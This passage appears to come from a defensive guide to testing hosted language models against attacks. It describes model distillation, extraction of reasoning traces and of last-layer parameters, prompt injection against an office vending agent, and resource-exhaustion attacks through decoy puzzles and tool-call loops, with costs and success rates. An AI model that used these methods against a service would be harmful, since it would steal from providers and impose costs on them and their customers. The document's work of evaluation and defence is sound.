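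The settings also favoured the defender. Liu and colleagues didn't tune the added parameters for each budget, and they always kept the final version of the surrogate. At 10,000 queries, SeqKD's repetition rose from 0.12 to 0.46, which any attacker would notice and correct by stopping earlier or training more gently. A red team should let its simulated attacker tune its training and choose the best version using a small set of practice questions, with a separate set for the final score.

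The Frontier Model Forum states that a surrogate's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the attacker obtains and how much computing power is available for training. The benchmark results don't contradict this, but they show that more answers help little when the model being trained can already do the tasks or the attacker trains it badly.

### Controls

Liu and colleagues report no score for the starting model before training, and none for the target model on the same tests. Their comparisons between attacks don't need either score, but a provider that wants to know its exposure needs both. The scope's criterion uses them to calculate the share of the gap that the surrogate closes:

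$$G = \frac{a_S - a_0}{a_T - a_0}$$

where $a_0$ is the starting model's score, $a_S$ the surrogate's and $a_T$ the target model's. Suppose the starting model solves 40% of the coding tasks, the target model 80% and the surrogate 62%. Then $G = 22/40 = 55\%$, and the attack has met the criterion.

The surrogate might have improved almost as much without the target model, though. Training on any set of decent worked answers teaches a model to finish its code and present it in the form the test expects. The team therefore trains another copy of the starting model, with the same settings, on the same number of freely available examples. If that copy scores 55%, the target model's answers account for 7 points of the surrogate's improvement, and the attacker could have gained the other 15 from the free examples. The provider would still record the criterion as met, but it would have much less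 reason to restrict its customers.

Attackers can also use reinforcement learning to improve a surrogate without anyone else's answers. The surrogate attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a capable attacker would copy first and then use reinforcement learning. They compared the methods on three sets of mathematics problems, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the target.

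| Starting model | Before training | Copying only | Reinforcement learning only | Copying, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |

Copying alone seems to raise the Llama model's score by 17.6 points and the Qwen model's by 26.6. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, though, the stolen answers add 6.2 points for Llama and only half a point for Qwen. A team that tested with only the Qwen model could conclude that its service's answers have almost no value to an attacker. It is safer to test with at least two starting models from different families, and to include a surrogate trained with reinforcement learning but no copied answers.

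The remaining control is to keep the queries the same. When Liu and colleagues compare budgets, the 100 pool queries are the first 100 of the 1,000, which are the first 1,000 of the 10,000. When they test a defence that alters answers, they ask the same questions with the defence off and on, producing "clean" and "protected" answers, and train a new surrogate on each set with all other settings fixed. They also remove from the pool every prompt that exactly matches a test question. Exact matching misses reworded questions, so a team with its own coding tasks should preferably write some that have never been public.

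### Why the defences have no common score

The ten defences have four different aims, and each aim needs its own measure.

| Aim | Defences | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise extraction from its queries | MMD, PRADA, SEAT | Share of attack traffic and of ordinary traffic flagged |
| Spoil the answers as training data (anti-distillation) | Antidistillation sampling, DOGe, Trace Rewriting | Change in the surrogate's capability and fidelity |
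| Leave a signal that a surrogate inherits (provenance) | ADFP, GINSEW, Radioactivity | Strength of the signal in the surrogate |
| Recognise a copy by its behaviour (lineage) | DuFFin | Separation of copies from other models |

A single score would require someone to decide how many points of lost capability equal one successful identification. It can also conflict with a defense's aim. A provenance signal is meant to support a later accusation of copying, so it may work perfectly even when the surrogate is as good as ever.

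### Testing defences that spoil the answers

Anti-distillation defences alter answers so that they remain useful to a reader but teach a surrogate less. Antidistillation sampling changes the odds of each token as the model writes. Trace Rewriting rewords the finished text. For these tests, Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target model and Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction training, as the starting model. The budget was 1,000, and the table shows the surrogates' average accuracy.

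| Attack | Clean answers | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |

The only large drop came from using antidistillation sampling against QEDKS, whose surrogate lost 3.5 points of accuracy and fell in fidelity from 0.142 to −0.074. SODA's surrogate did slightly better with the same defence than without it. Trace Rewriting reduced accuracy for all three attacks, but by less than a point each time. A provider that had tested only against QEDKS would have chosen antidistillation sampling because of a result that doesn't carry over to the other attacks. The missing starting score matters here too, because a defence can do little to a surrogate that learned little from the clean answers.

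The team must also measure how much the defence worsens the answers paying customers get. Javaheri and colleagues tried antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the target model's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. They consider even the 10% loss too much for a commercial service. Immediately after copying, the surrogates trained on altered answers did worse than one trained on clean answers. Reinforcement learning then almost eliminated the difference at the two lower strengths, and those surrogates ended up better than one that had copied nothing. The difference remained at the highest strength, but at that setting the target model gave bad answers to everyone. Any test of such a defence should therefore score the surrogate again after reinforcement learning.

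An attacker can also adapt while training the copy. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) models this as a contest between a provider that must keep its answers useful and an attacker who gives more weight to the most valuable examples. A simulated attacker who gives equal weight to every answer, including the spoiled ones, is easier to stop.

Some defences work only against an attacker with many accounts. In one, Diao and colleagues leave the model unchanged and control the random numbers that determine which token it picks. Similar questions from different accounts receive the same random numbers, while repeated questions from one account receive fresh ones. A customer with one account therefore notices no difference, but an attacker who spreads similar questions over many accounts collects similar answers. In the simplest case, where every account makes the same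 request, $K$ accounts with $T$ requests each yield $T$ different answers instead of $KT$. An attacker with 50 accounts and 200 requests on each would pay for 10,000 answers and get only 200 different ones. The theoretical bound on the difference between the surrogate's error on its training data and on new data then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{KT}$.

Real questions vary, so the loss is smaller in practice, but Diao and colleagues also measured worse surrogates in mathematics and coding. The defence would never be triggered by the one-account attacker in the example scope, or by a test at temperature 0, which involves no random choice. To test it, a provider that relies on this defence has to add accounts to the scope and collect the answers at the temperature its customers use.

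### Testing defences that leave a traceable signal

A provenance defence biases the model's choice of words according to a secret key. The bias is meant to be too slight for readers to notice, but a surrogate trained on enough of the text may learn it, and the provider can then look for it in a suspected copy. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes rewriting designed both to carry such a signal and to make the text less useful for training. A team has to test the two functions separately, because either can fail while the other works.

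The results for Radioactivity, one of the benchmark's three provenance defences, show why the test needs a surrogate trained on clean answers. The detector reports a p-value, which is the probability that a model not trained on marked text would show a signal at least that strong by chance. A low p-value counts as evidence of copying.

| Attack | Surrogate trained on clean answers | Surrogate trained on marked answers |
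|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
| SODA | 0.0275 | 0.177 |

For QEDKS, the marked surrogate gives a p-value of about 1 in 40 million, but the clean surrogate, which never saw a marked answer, gives practically the same value. The detector was therefore responding to something other than the mark, and a provider without the clean control could have accused an innocent company. For SODA, the clean surrogate looks more suspicious than the marked one. The other two methods were no more useful to a provider. ADFP found no signal for SeqKD or SODA and a negligible one for QEDKS. GINSEW's scores were all below one part in a quintillion, with or without the mark.

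Attackers may reword the answers before training on them, so Liu and colleagues also tested automatic paraphrase and translation into French and back, using SeqKD and the Llama models. The p-value for Radioactivity was 0.309 with marked answers, 0.528 after paraphrase and 0.797 after translation, compared with 0.901 with clean answers. The signal faded with rewriting, but a p-value of 0.309 was already too high to be convincing. Testing whether a signal resists paraphrase makes sense only if the marked surrogate is clearly distinguishable from the clean one before any rewriting.

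Rewriting the answers also makes the attacker's surrogate worse. With the Radioactivity mark, paraphrasing lowered the surrogate's accuracy from 58.1% to 56.1% and its fidelity from 0.377 to 0.173. Translation lowered them to 48.6% and 0.088. The team should report these losses next to the detector's result, since an attacker gains nothing by removing the mark if doing so ruins the surrogate. The losses are specific to the two tools tested, since better rewriting tools would presumably do less damage.

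DuFFin, which requires no mark, puts 508 multiple-choice questions to a suspected model and counts how often its answers agree with the target model's. Liu and colleagues compared three surrogates with four models that were not copies. The surrogate had the higher agreement in only two of the twelve pairs, whereas guessing would have got about six right. The choice of comparison models explains part of this result. Three of the four came from the Qwen family, like the target model, and Qwen's own small instruction-trained model had the highest agreement of all (70.5%). A lineage test needs relatives of the target model among its controls, because those are the models it is most likely to misidentify as copies.

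### What hiding the reasoning is worth

A provider that shows users only a summary of its model's reasoning can test this control by training one surrogate with the full reasoning and one without it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes such a study. Both surrogates started from the same pretrained model. One was trained on what users normally see, which is the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's use of tools, and the other was trained on the exact reasoning.

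The training material consisted of programming and defensive security work, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report that gives figures from OpenAI's charts. OpenAI then gave both surrogates light reinforcement learning and scored them on two security tests. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers. The scores depend on the inference budget, which is the number of tokens a surrogate may use on a task. The largest budget was about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count.

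| Stage and inference budget | Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning, largest budget | ExploitBench | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| Before reinforcement learning, largest budget | SEC-bench Pro | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| After reinforcement learning, largest budget | ExploitBench | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| After reinforcement learning, largest budget | SEC-bench Pro | 30.6% | 38.4% |
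| After reinforcement learning, about 16,000 tokens | ExploitBench | 18.0% | 13.6% |

At the largest token budget, the surrogate trained on full reasoning scored about 10 points higher on ExploitBench and 8 points higher on SEC-bench Pro. At about 16,000 tokens, it scored lower. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* also reports that, after the additional training, this surrogate led only at the largest budget. It may do worse at smaller budgets because it has learned to reason at length and runs out of tokens before it finishes.

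OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of offensive security skills. The figures support this for an attacker who can use a lot of computation on each task, as a well-funded one could. But the surrogate trained on summaries still reached 26.2%, so the figures don't support treating hidden reasoning as a barrier. That surrogate's score on SEC-bench Pro rose from 1.5% to 30.6% with reinforcement learning, so a test that stopped before reinforcement learning would have made summaries look almost useless to an attacker.

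Javaheri and colleagues found an even smaller benefit from hiding reasoning. In their mathematics experiments, surrogates that learned from summaries and answers did about as well after reinforcement learning as those that learned from full reasoning. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because Javaheri and colleagues used surrogates of at most 3 billion parameters and, in their standard set-up, limited answers to 2,048 tokens. OpenAI's surrogate with full reasoning also had no advantage at small budgets. Nobody has yet published a comparison using the same surrogates and tasks at both short and long budgets, which would settle the question. Until then, a provider should score its own surrogates at several inference budgets, including the largest that a serious attacker could pay for.

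## Testing what the interface reveals beyond the answer

Comparing surrogates trained on summaries with those trained on full reasoning is useful only if outsiders can't get the full reasoning some other way. That condition needs its own test, because customers of a hosted model receive not only answers but also token counts for billing, error messages, pauses between streamed tokens and any optional data the interface offers.

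### An inventory of channels

The team begins by listing every channel through which information leaves the service, with the disclosure control that covers it.

| Channel | What it could reveal | Disclosure control |
|---|---|---|
| Answer text | The model's abilities, memorised training data, the hidden system prompt, protected reasoning | Training the model to refuse, and classifiers that check output |
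| Token probabilities | The width of the model and its last layer, and extra training material for a surrogate | Withholding them, or refusing to combine them with settings that change the odds |
| Embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, used in search) | Enough to train a copy of the embedding model | Quotas and shortened lists |
| Reasoning summaries | Steps of the full reasoning, if a summary follows it too closely | A length limit and a check for overlap |
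| Tool-call arguments (the values a model sends to an outside tool) | Reasoning or system prompt text that the model copies into them | The same output classifiers that check answers |
| Error messages | Software versions, hidden limits, which safeguard blocked a request | Generic messages, with the details in an internal log |
| Token counts | The length of hidden reasoning or of a hidden prompt | Rounding, as far as billing allows |
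| Timing | How busy the service is, and roughly how long the model reasoned | Buffering the output before sending it |

The answer text alone needs several tests. Zhao and colleagues treat copying behaviour, recovering training data and stealing prompts as separate attacks, each with its own definition of success. For instance, a recovered passage counts only if it is similar enough to a real passage in the training data, which the provider can check because it has the data.

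One test covers several rows of the table. The team puts a random string in the test copy's system prompt, sends ordinary and hostile traffic, then searches for the string in everything that comes back, including tool-call arguments and errors. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's output classifiers also check the values that its models pass to tools, because reasoning could end up there without appearing in the answer. A search for an exact string misses paraphrases, so finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing leaked.

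Some controls affect other channels or other customers. After an extraction campaign in July 2026, OpenAI added checks that hold back streamed output if it might expose reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Holding text back also hides the pauses between tokens, but it makes honest customers wait longer. Customers need token counts to check their bills, but in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) used the counts to check the reasoning they had recovered, since they had no true trace for comparison.

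The inventory should have a separate copy for each route to the model. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI still had to ensure that partner-hosted deployments had the same protections as its own. New features also add channels. In October 2026, OpenAI fixed a reasoning leak that outsiders had found in a feature its earlier fixes did not cover, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*.

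### Recovering parameters from token probabilities

Token probabilities look harmless, but they can reveal an exact fact about a model's construction. The last step of a language model is a multiplication. Earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden state $g$, and $h$ is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies $g$ by a matrix $W$ to produce $l$ scores, one for each token in the vocabulary:

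$$z = Wg$$

The software then converts these scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. The first LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this difference to measure the width of commercial models from outside in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

A toy model with four tokens and a width of two shows how. Let the last layer be

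$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) |
| B | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4, −2) |
| C | (3, −1) | (3, −1, 2, 4) |

The scores for C are exactly twice those for A minus those for B. Any further prompt would also give scores that are a mixture of those for A and B, because two hidden numbers determine all four scores. An outsider who sees only the scores can count two independent sets of scores and conclude that the width is two.

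For a real model, the outsider places the scores from $n$ prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix $Q$. If $H$ is the matrix of the corresponding hidden states, then

$$Q = WH, \qquad \text{rank}(Q) \le h$$

where the rank is the number of independent columns. With slightly more than $h$ varied prompts, the rank normally reaches $h$ and stops growing. Rounding prevents real scores from being exact mixtures of one another, so the outsider uses singular values, which measure how far the answers extend in each independent direction. They drop sharply after the first $h$. In a toy model of width 64, built by Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, they fell by fourteen orders of magnitude at that point.

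Carlini and colleagues tried the calculation on six open models. For five of them, the result was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. The same data also yield $W$, though only up to multiplication by an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. Some ambiguity is unavoidable, since doubling $W$ and halving every hidden state would leave the scores unchanged.

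With OpenAI's permission, the researchers then attacked five of its commercial models, and OpenAI confirmed the widths they recovered for all five. They extracted the matrix only from ada and babbage, so the costs of extracting it from the other three are estimates.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
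| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The number of requests was a bigger obstacle than the price. Finding the width took up to 2 million requests for ada and up to 40 million for each gpt-3.5-turbo model. At the example service's limit of 60 requests a minute, one account would need 23 days to send 2 million and about 15 months to send 40 million.

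OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the widths of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. Withholding them did little to keep gpt-3.5-turbo's width secret, because Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same leak. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they published an estimate of about 4,096, which cost them under $1,000 to obtain.

Learning a model's last layer does little direct harm. The model's width is a clue to its total size, which providers often conceal, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences. In LLaMA 65B, the last layer holds about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total.

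The attack depended on two optional features of the interface: token probabilities and logit bias, which lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Access to both made the attack about ten times cheaper. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive. The researchers suggested removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refusing requests that use both features. Each of these changes would restrict customers who use logit bias to control a model's output.

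A badly designed request limit can reveal the model's width. Suppose a provider sets the number of logit-bias requests allowed per prompt to one fifth of the width, so that nobody can collect enough scores. For a width of 4,096, the service would refuse the 820th request, and an outsider could multiply 819 by five to get 4,095, close to the true width. The provider must therefore choose a limit that doesn't depend on the width.

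Adding noise to the scores protects the matrix better than the width. In Khilar's toy model, the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but the calculation still found a width of 64 when the noise was as large as the scores. Noise that strong would also make the probabilities almost useless to customers, so a provider that wants to hide the width should test whether its noise does so.

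Nobody has extended the method below the last layer. Khilar argues that the model's outputs don't contain the information needed to do so. In a toy model with another layer underneath, 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in one matrix could change without affecting any output, so no number of queries would reveal them. Whether this holds for realistic architectures is an open question.

Parameter recovery is a convenient test for a provider because the provider already knows the right answer. The team runs the calculation through the public interface with every permitted combination of settings and compares each result with the model's true width.

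### Automating the search for leaks

Testers have no comparable formula for protected reasoning. Whether it leaks depends on how the model responds to particular wording, so testers have to try many requests, and they increasingly use another model to do this. The attacker model sends a request, and the service answers with all its safeguards running. A grader compares everything returned with the true reasoning, which the provider has on its own machines. The attacker then changes its approach and tries again until it reaches a limit on effort. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet the criterion.

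The attacker model should see the service's response but not the grader's score. A real attacker has no true reasoning trace to compare against and can't easily tell real reasoning from a plausible invention, so learning how close each attempt came would give the model an unrealistic advantage. Giving it the score is reasonable in a worst-case test if the team reports doing so.

#### Grader error

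Extraction is easier to grade than some other attacks because the goal is always the same and the tester already has the correct answer. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that no single grader covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, because attackers' goals vary.

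A grader that looks for matching phrases misses leaked reasoning that the model has reworded or translated. One that judges meaning may mistake a good explanation of the answer for a leak, because an honest explanation shares many steps with the reasoning behind the answer. Anthropic acknowledged that the grading of its 2025 jailbreak tests could contain both kinds of error, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system*.

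False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 0.2% of 10,000 attempts succeed and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the failures. It reports 20 real successes and about 100 false ones, so the measured rate is 1.2%, six times the true one. At a true rate of 54%, the same grader would report 54.5%. If the team knows the share of real leaks the grader catches, $s$, and the share of failures it wrongly flags, $f$, it can correct the measured rate $m$:

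$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

To estimate $s$ and $f$, people have to read a sample of the transcripts. When successes are this rare, they can read every transcript the grader flagged, plus a random selection of the rest.

#### Attacker diversity

A low success rate may only mean that the attacker kept trying the same thing. OpenAI has observed that automated red teamers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. Using several attacker models helps, but averaging their results can hide the most successful one. If five attackers never succeed and a sixth succeeds in 1.2% of its attempts, the average is 0.2%, but a real adversary would choose the sixth.

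Cisco recommends reporting a success rate for each attack strategy, because models differ widely in how well they resist any given one. In a 2026 study, it tried to make 15 commercial models break their safety rules, using both single requests and conversations in which the attacker could adapt. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single requests to 24.7% in conversations, while the rate against Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. Because either kind of attack can be the more successful one, a team should test both.

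Attack success also depends on a model's settings. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) adds that none of the public benchmarks or model documents the researchers reviewed showed this kind of variation. The study did not test extraction, but an extraction test of one configuration could also miss differences between settings.

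#### Effort limits

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort the attack took. The team should set limits on the number of attempts, the turns in each conversation and the tokens the attacker may use, then report how success changes as these limits rise. In January 2025, OpenAI similarly measured attack success against both the attacker's resources and the computation the target model used. Giving the target more computation often reduced success to nearly zero, with significant exceptions.

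For a secret that does its damage after one disclosure, such as a password in a system prompt, the team should calculate the chance of at least one success. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance over $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. An adaptive attacker learns from failures, so its attempts aren't independent and the true figure could be higher.

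### OpenAI's test of reasoning extraction

In November 2026, OpenAI published results from an automated test of this kind, in which the attackers adapted to the service's responses. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI combined the results of six attacker models, each with only the information available to an outside user. The table shows the average attack success rates.

| Reasoning the attacker sought | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
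|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

After the update, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 270 times less often for an earlier request and about 25 times less often for the current one. Reasoning from earlier requests had been much easier to obtain, but reasoning from the current request now leaks more often than reasoning from earlier ones.

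Both the model and its safeguards changed between the two columns, so the results don't show how much either contributed. Testing the old model with the new safeguards would help separate their effects. This should be feasible, since OpenAI has begun to apply some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra. The results would be especially useful to a provider that can't replace its model soon.

If the lower rates are accurate, they would make large-scale collection much harder but not impossible. Suppose an attacker wants 10,000 traces from the example service, and each attempt takes one typical request. At a 54% success rate, the attacker needs about 18,500 requests, which cost $41. At 0.2%, the attacker needs 5 million requests, which cost $11,000 and take one account 58 days. A company could easily pay that, so the provider mainly benefits from having 270 times as much attack traffic to notice.

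OpenAI did not publish the share of legitimate requests that its new safeguards wrongly block, according to 日本時事新聞. Without that number, outsiders cannot judge how much the improvement harms legitimate users, since a service that refused everything would score 0%. The safeguards can also affect ordinary software. If a developer's program shortens or edits earlier parts of a conversation, GPT-6.2 discards the reasoning that came after the edit and has to reason again, which takes more tokens and time and can make the answer worse. A test of disclosure controls should therefore include customers' normal programs as well as attacks.

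In October 2026, Anthropic reported a false positive rate below 0.1% for its safeguards and said that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. A rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 wrongly blocked requests in every million. The fall in extracted tokens can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates, because Anthropic measured it in live traffic, where the total also falls if attackers give up or move to another provider. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic also had internal and external teams attack its filters and fixed the gaps they found.

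### How far automation can replace human testers

The best evidence for automated attackers comes from prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained against a group of defending models. The attacker earned rewards for causing a valid failure, and the defenders for resisting while still completing their tasks. OpenAI then had the attacker and human red teamers attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios outside the attacker's training. The attacker succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%.

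GPT-Red also attacked the AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation in which it could see the agent's tool calls, then achieved all three of its goals against the real machine, including cancelling another customer's order. This result supports testing on replicas, because it shows that an attack developed on a close copy can work on the live system.

Three differences make it doubtful that the 84% would carry over to extraction. A successful injection usually produces a visible action, such as a changed price, while an attacker seeking hidden reasoning gets text that the model may have invented. GPT-Red also had extensive training in prompt injection, and a model without equivalent training in extraction might do no better than a person. Finally, a scenario counts as broken after one working attack, but someone collecting training data needs an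 attack that works thousands of times without the provider stopping it.

Training a model against an automated attacker can also make that attacker a less informative test. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This is strong evidence that the model resists GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that it resists attackers with different methods. OpenAI continues to use human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red. To learn whether automation works for extraction, a provider could give people and an attacker model the same access, time and number of queries on its own service, then compare which leaks each finds.

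## Measuring how much computation an attacker can consume

The tests so far measure what an outsider can take from a service. A resource exhaustion test measures what an outsider can make it spend, starting with the provider's cost for one request:

$$C = c_{\text{in}}\, n_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}}\, n_{\text{out}}$$

Here $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output tokens, and $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ are the machine time and energy the provider uses per input and output token. Hidden reasoning counts as output. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula with a separate term for reasoning and one rate for all tokens. Both formulas are approximations because every decoding pass also reads the KV cache, which grows with the answer. The ten-thousandth token of an answer therefore takes more machine time and energy than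 the tenth.

Suppose running the example service costs its provider half the list prices, or $0.50 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. A typical request then costs $0.0011 to serve, and the largest costs $0.012. The amplification factor is the serving cost divided by what the attacker pays, so it depends heavily on the payment plan.

### Who bears the loss

The table assumes an attacker who sends 500 of the largest requests a day for 30 days.

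| Access | Attacker pays | Loss falls on | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per token | $360 | Nobody, since the provider spends $180 | 0.5 |
| Subscription at $20 a month | $20 | The provider, which spends $180 | 9 |
| Free tier | Nothing | The provider, which spends $180 | Undefined |
| Free chatbot that another business runs on the service | Nothing | That business, which owes the provider $360 | Undefined |

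When the attacker pays nothing, the factor can't rank attacks, so the team should report the loss per account per day. In the last row, the provider profits from the attack while its customer loses money. The provider's financial records would not reveal the problem, so the customer needs its own spending cap.

Researchers also use "amplification" for the ratio of output tokens to input tokens. The shortest prompts from Liu, Wang and colleagues averaged 60 tokens and produced outputs of about 17,000, a ratio of 287. An attacker who pays per token pays for all 17,000, so a high token ratio doesn't change the amplification factor in money. The ratio matters when a provider limits or charges for requests or input but not output.

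### How attackers inflate the work

An attacker's simplest method is to keep an answer from ending. A model stops when it generates an end-of-sequence token, and some inputs make that token unlikely. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for attacks in which the attacker sees only the model's answers. Its Over-Generation Factor is the length of an answer divided by the model's context window (the amount of text the model is built to handle at once). Its stall rate is the share of answers that reach the length limit without ending.

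One of the two automated attackers uses evolutionary search to find strings of three to seven English words. On the small model Phi-3-mini, these strings reached an average factor of 1.39. Prompts that openly asked for endless text reached 0.96, so a team should try such requests before building an automated attacker. The second attacker, trained with reinforcement learning, raised the factor on the same model from 0.66 to 2.70 and the stall rate from 2.3% to 46%. On Llama-2-13B-chat it reached only 0.50, and no answer stalled. The tested models were small and older. Token counts are safer to report than factors, which depend on the size of the model's context window. A factor of 2.70 on Phi-3-mini is about 11,000 tokens, but the same output would be a factor of 0.08 on a model with a window of 131,072 tokens.

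In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar search against commercial services, using only the length of each answer as feedback. Reaching their limit of 4,096 tokens cost about $0.10 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the prompts they found for one model carried over well only to models fine-tuned on the same data, and mostly drew fewer than 800 tokens from unrelated models. A provider therefore can't test a new model by replaying prompts found for an older one.

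Reasoning models are a second target because the model itself controls how long it reasons. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained an attacker model to write short puzzles that lead to very long reasoning. Waiting for the victim's answer after each attempt would have slowed training, because the time per query rose from 23 seconds to 191 in their timing test as the attack improved. They therefore trained a small predictor to estimate the reasoning length in about 0.2 milliseconds. This table gives the average number of tokens that several models generated.

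| Model | Simple factual questions | Contest mathematics | Attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 |
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| Average of all ten models tested | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

The attack produced 16 times as many tokens as simple questions did, but only 1.6 times as many as contest mathematics, so by token count a student working on hard problems looks much like an attacker. Removing or swapping the premises of mathematics problems also made answers up to 26.1 times longer in *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

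A third kind of attacker never contacts the model. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) planted decoy problems in web pages and other material that an application retrieves for its users. The model works on the decoy in its hidden reasoning, then answers the user's question correctly, so the user has no reason to complain. Reasoning grew 13-fold, 46-fold and 12-fold on three sets of questions, and up to 17-fold in coding agents that read poisoned files. How hard a problem is for people is a poor guide to how many reasoning tokens it uses. A Sudoku averaged about 21,000 across three models, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad averaged about 8,900. Whoever runs the application pays for the added reasoning each time a visitor's question retrieves the planted text, while the attacker pays only to place it.

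A fourth method, the tool-call loop, applies to agents. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, altered tool servers so that each tool withheld its result over many calls and required a long message from the model each time. The agent still finished its task. With Llama-3.3-70B, the attack met its criterion in 96.2% of one benchmark's tasks, compared with a normal completion rate of 98.1%, and used an average of 81,830 tokens instead of 260. Mistral Large had the largest multiple in the study, 658, going from 87 tokens to 57,255. Llama used more tokens despite its smaller multiple, which is a good reason to report both figures.

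A cap on each answer doesn't limit how many calls an agent makes in a loop. If an agent on the example service makes 20 calls of the largest size allowed, they cost $0.48 in total, or 218 times the price of a typical request.

The fifth target is the guardrail, a second model that checks each of an agent's actions before the agent carries it out. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found that six earlier attacks lengthened guardrails' reasoning by at most 20%, because a guardrail inspects a planted puzzle without trying to solve it. Text that resembled the guardrail's own form of analysis made the reasoning 13 to 63 times longer across eight models. The longest single check took 12 minutes, 148 times its normal duration, though the average slowdown through the same channel was eightfold. When several agents shared one guardrail, a single poisoned agent made the others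 wait 113 to 146 seconds, a delay that a team testing only the main model would miss.

### From one request to a shared server

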